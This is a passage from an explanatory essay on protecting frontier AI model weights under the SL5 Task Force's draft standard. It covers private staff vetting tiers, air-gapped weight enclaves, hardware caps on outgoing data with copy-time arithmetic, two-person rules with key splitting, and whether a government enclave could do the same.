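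In her 2025 talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, explained why companies can't simply adopt government practice. Clearances take too long, many of the best engineers aren't American citizens, and few of them want to move to a data centre in the desert. She also thought that compartmentalising information as strictly as secret programmes do would reduce productivity too much. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, by contrast, make compartmentalisation the central principle for protecting research secrets. Weights need less of it when researchers work through the kind of interface RAND recommends.

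Thiergart suggested that the government could reward good security with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, and have intelligence agencies test companies' defences. Rewards may be necessary because security is expensive, and *Implications of the AI security gap*, a post on an AI safety forum, warns that measures strong enough to stop state attackers would slow research a lot, including safety research. If only one developer adopts them, it falls behind its competitors, so a government that wants SL5 may have to require it of all developers.

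### A classified building with private staff

The SL5 Task Force's draft standard calls for buildings like those used for classified work, but not for a workforce with security clearances. Thiergart and colleagues start with an air-gapped network, which can connect several sites, where the company trains models, does research and uses models internally. Within that network, smaller "Weight Enclaves" hold only the machines that need to read the weights directly.

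Researchers can't write and run code interactively in a Weight Enclave. They have to finish it outside, test it and get it signed first. They can still try things quickly on the wider network, where AI models may also run their own experiments in confined environments. So few people have a reason to log in to the machines that hold the weights, and the access list can be short without stopping research.

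The buildings follow ICD 705, the rules for compartmented intelligence, but the company's own security chief certifies them. The staff have private vetting instead of government clearances, in five tiers called Sensitivity Levels:

| Tier | Vetting and monitoring | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring |
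| SenL-3 | Disclosure form; closer monitoring | Also report foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their references | Also give notice of travel; accept two-person approval |
| SenL-5 (weight custodians) | Same interviews; intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months | Also special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the job |

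The task force calls the disclosure form a "Private SF-86", after the government's clearance form. It covers similar information, but the company can check the answers only against sources legally open to private employers. The completed forms would also be very useful to a foreign recruiter, as the government's files were after hackers stole them in 2015.

The draft also requires chips that decrypt the weights only internally and prevent even the host computer's administrators from reading them. Today's commercial chips don't fully meet this requirement.

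The public cannot access any part of the SL5 network. The task force has in mind a developer whose AI is close to automating AI research and whose models are worth more used inside the company than sold. Like sole government custody, private SL5 therefore protects weights only while every copy stays behind the air gap.

### How the cap on outgoing data works

The draft puts the cap on outgoing data in hardware, so that it works even if attackers control the software inside a Weight Enclave and nobody has noticed them. For a file of $S$ bits and a cap of $r$ bits per second, copying the whole file takes at least $S/r$ seconds. A 2 TB file has $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits, so

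$$\frac{1.6 \times 10^{13}}{10^{10}} = 1{,}600 \text{ seconds} \approx 27 \text{ minutes}$$

at 10 gigabits per second.

The table compares several caps. The third column is for a compressed copy a quarter of the original size, which may work nearly as well. The last column shows how much text the model could send to its users, assuming 32 bits per token.

| Cap | Time to copy 2 TB | Time to copy 0.5 TB | Tokens per second |
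|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 312 million |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours | 31 million |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days | 312,500 |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 46 days | 31,250 |

A thief would probably take longer than this, because the model's real answers use some of the capacity. A thief who used only a tenth of a 1 Mbit/s link, to avoid attention, would need about five years to copy the full file. But a developer may keep the same weights in several enclaves, and an attacker who controlled four of them could take a different quarter of the compressed file from each and finish in about 12 days.

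RAND's experts disagreed heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful with almost no side effects, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both could be right about different settings. A cap of 1 Mbit/s supports about 600 AI agents that each write 50 tokens a second, which is enough for a small research team but far too few for a service with millions of customers. Automated research might need many thousands of agents, and for that Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and removing the model's reasoning before the answer leaves. If only a tenth of the text had to leave, the same cap would support about 6,000 agents.

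The draft doesn't set a figure for the cap, because the right one depends on the model's size and the attackers the developer expects. According to the draft, the method works only while weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

A cap on network transfers doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive. The draft also requires any transfer above the cap to go on encrypted physical media, so training a model across several sites might mean moving drives between them every day. The cap therefore mainly protects against outsiders, and against insiders who only have network access. The draft relies on other people to stop insiders who can enter the room.

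### Two people for every sensitive action

The draft's two-person rule requires two authorised people to be present at all times in the areas that house the SL5 network. Only SenL-5 staff may enter these areas without an escort. Sensitive computer operations, such as moving weights or using their encryption keys, need approval from two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian.

A company can enforce this by splitting an encryption key. Take the key $K$, a string of bits, and a random string $A$ of the same length. One custodian gets $A$ and the other gets

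$$B = K \oplus A$$

where $\oplus$ compares two strings bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Combining the halves gives back the key, since $A \oplus B = K$. Someone with only one half learns nothing about the key, because every possible key matches some value of the other half.

The rule makes recruitment much harder. In the previous section's example, a recruiter had about a 9 percent chance, or 1 in 11, of getting one person. The chance of getting two before anyone reports is

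$$\left(\frac{1}{11}\right)^2 = \frac{1}{121} \approx 0.8\%$$

The two recruits would also have to be paired at the right time. Frequently rotating the pairs makes this less likely, and the American government's security catalogue, on which the draft builds, advises organisations to consider rotation.

The second person may not pay attention. Snowden persuaded colleagues to give him their login details, and a custodian who lends a key or approves requests without reading them removes the protection. The rule works best when the second person understands the task well enough to notice a problem, so a guard with no technical training would be a poor choice.

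It also sets a lower limit on staff, because keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week. If each person works about 36 hours after holidays and sick leave, one site needs at least nine or ten custodians. Five sites would need nearly 50. That is still close to the "low tens" that some of RAND's experts wanted, but it leaves little room for anyone else.

Staying that low may be difficult under the draft. Every place where people connect to the SL5 network, including offices in cities such as San Francisco, has to meet the same entry rule, so hundreds of researchers would need either SenL-5 status or a constant escort. SenL-5 status wouldn't automatically let them read the weights, but it would let many more people near the hardware.

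### What the draft leaves open

Thiergart and colleagues say that private vetting may not be good enough against the states they have in mind. They think government involvement may be needed and suggest classified contracts, information sharing or new legal powers. Some good equipment is also hard for private companies to get. For example, the NSA certifies a stronger class of encryption device for the government and its contractors, and a government programme for trusted chip suppliers is mostly closed to other companies.

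The draft raises the questions of whether it means much for a company to certify its own buildings, how to screen foreign staff to an equal standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow the monitoring the draft requires. A developer in San Francisco might be able to build the facility but not legally monitor the people in it as closely as required.

The task force wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. Secure chips and buildings take years to design, so the first draft concentrates on what developers must start early. The effort may still be too late for its main purpose. The draft cites OpenAI's expectation of automated AI researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive wrote that AI was perhaps one or two years from building its own successor.

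### Could a government enclave keep an equally short list?

The draft's technical design doesn't require a private owner. A government enclave could use the same cap and key splitting, with just as few custodians, who would already hold government security clearances. A laboratory supercomputer with its own administrators would be the easiest place to start. An enclave on a large military or intelligence network would need more changes.

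The first obstacle is that the enclave would share administrators with the rest of the network. To keep them away from the weights, the agency would have to give the enclave its own login and backup services and pay specialists to run them for one small system. It would also have to refuse the network's managers the emergency access they usually expect.

The cap on outgoing data protects the weights less when a network has many users, even if none of them can open the weights, because the cap has to be higher to serve them all. Suppose a network has a million users and 1 percent are using the model at once, each receiving 50 tokens a second. The enclave would have to send 16 Mbit/s, enough to copy a 2 TB file in under 12 days or a compressed copy in three days. The agency could divide the servers into 16 groups, each with its own 1 Mbit/s cap, so that a thief would have to control all 16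 to copy the file that fast.

Staff rotation is harder to fix with hardware. American service members typically move to a new post every few years. With 50 posts and three-year tours, about 217 people would pass through the enclave in a decade. Only 50 could take the weights at any one time, so the yearly risk wouldn't rise in proportion to that total. But the agency would have to vet about 17 new people a year, and former staff would still know how the enclave works and who runs it. Colleagues who have just met are also less likely to notice when someone behaves strangely. The agency could avoid much of this by employing long-serving civilians, as long as it still changed who works with whom.

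The government could also let the developer's own cleared engineers run the enclave. This would keep the network's administrators away from the weights, but the developer's insiders would still be a risk.
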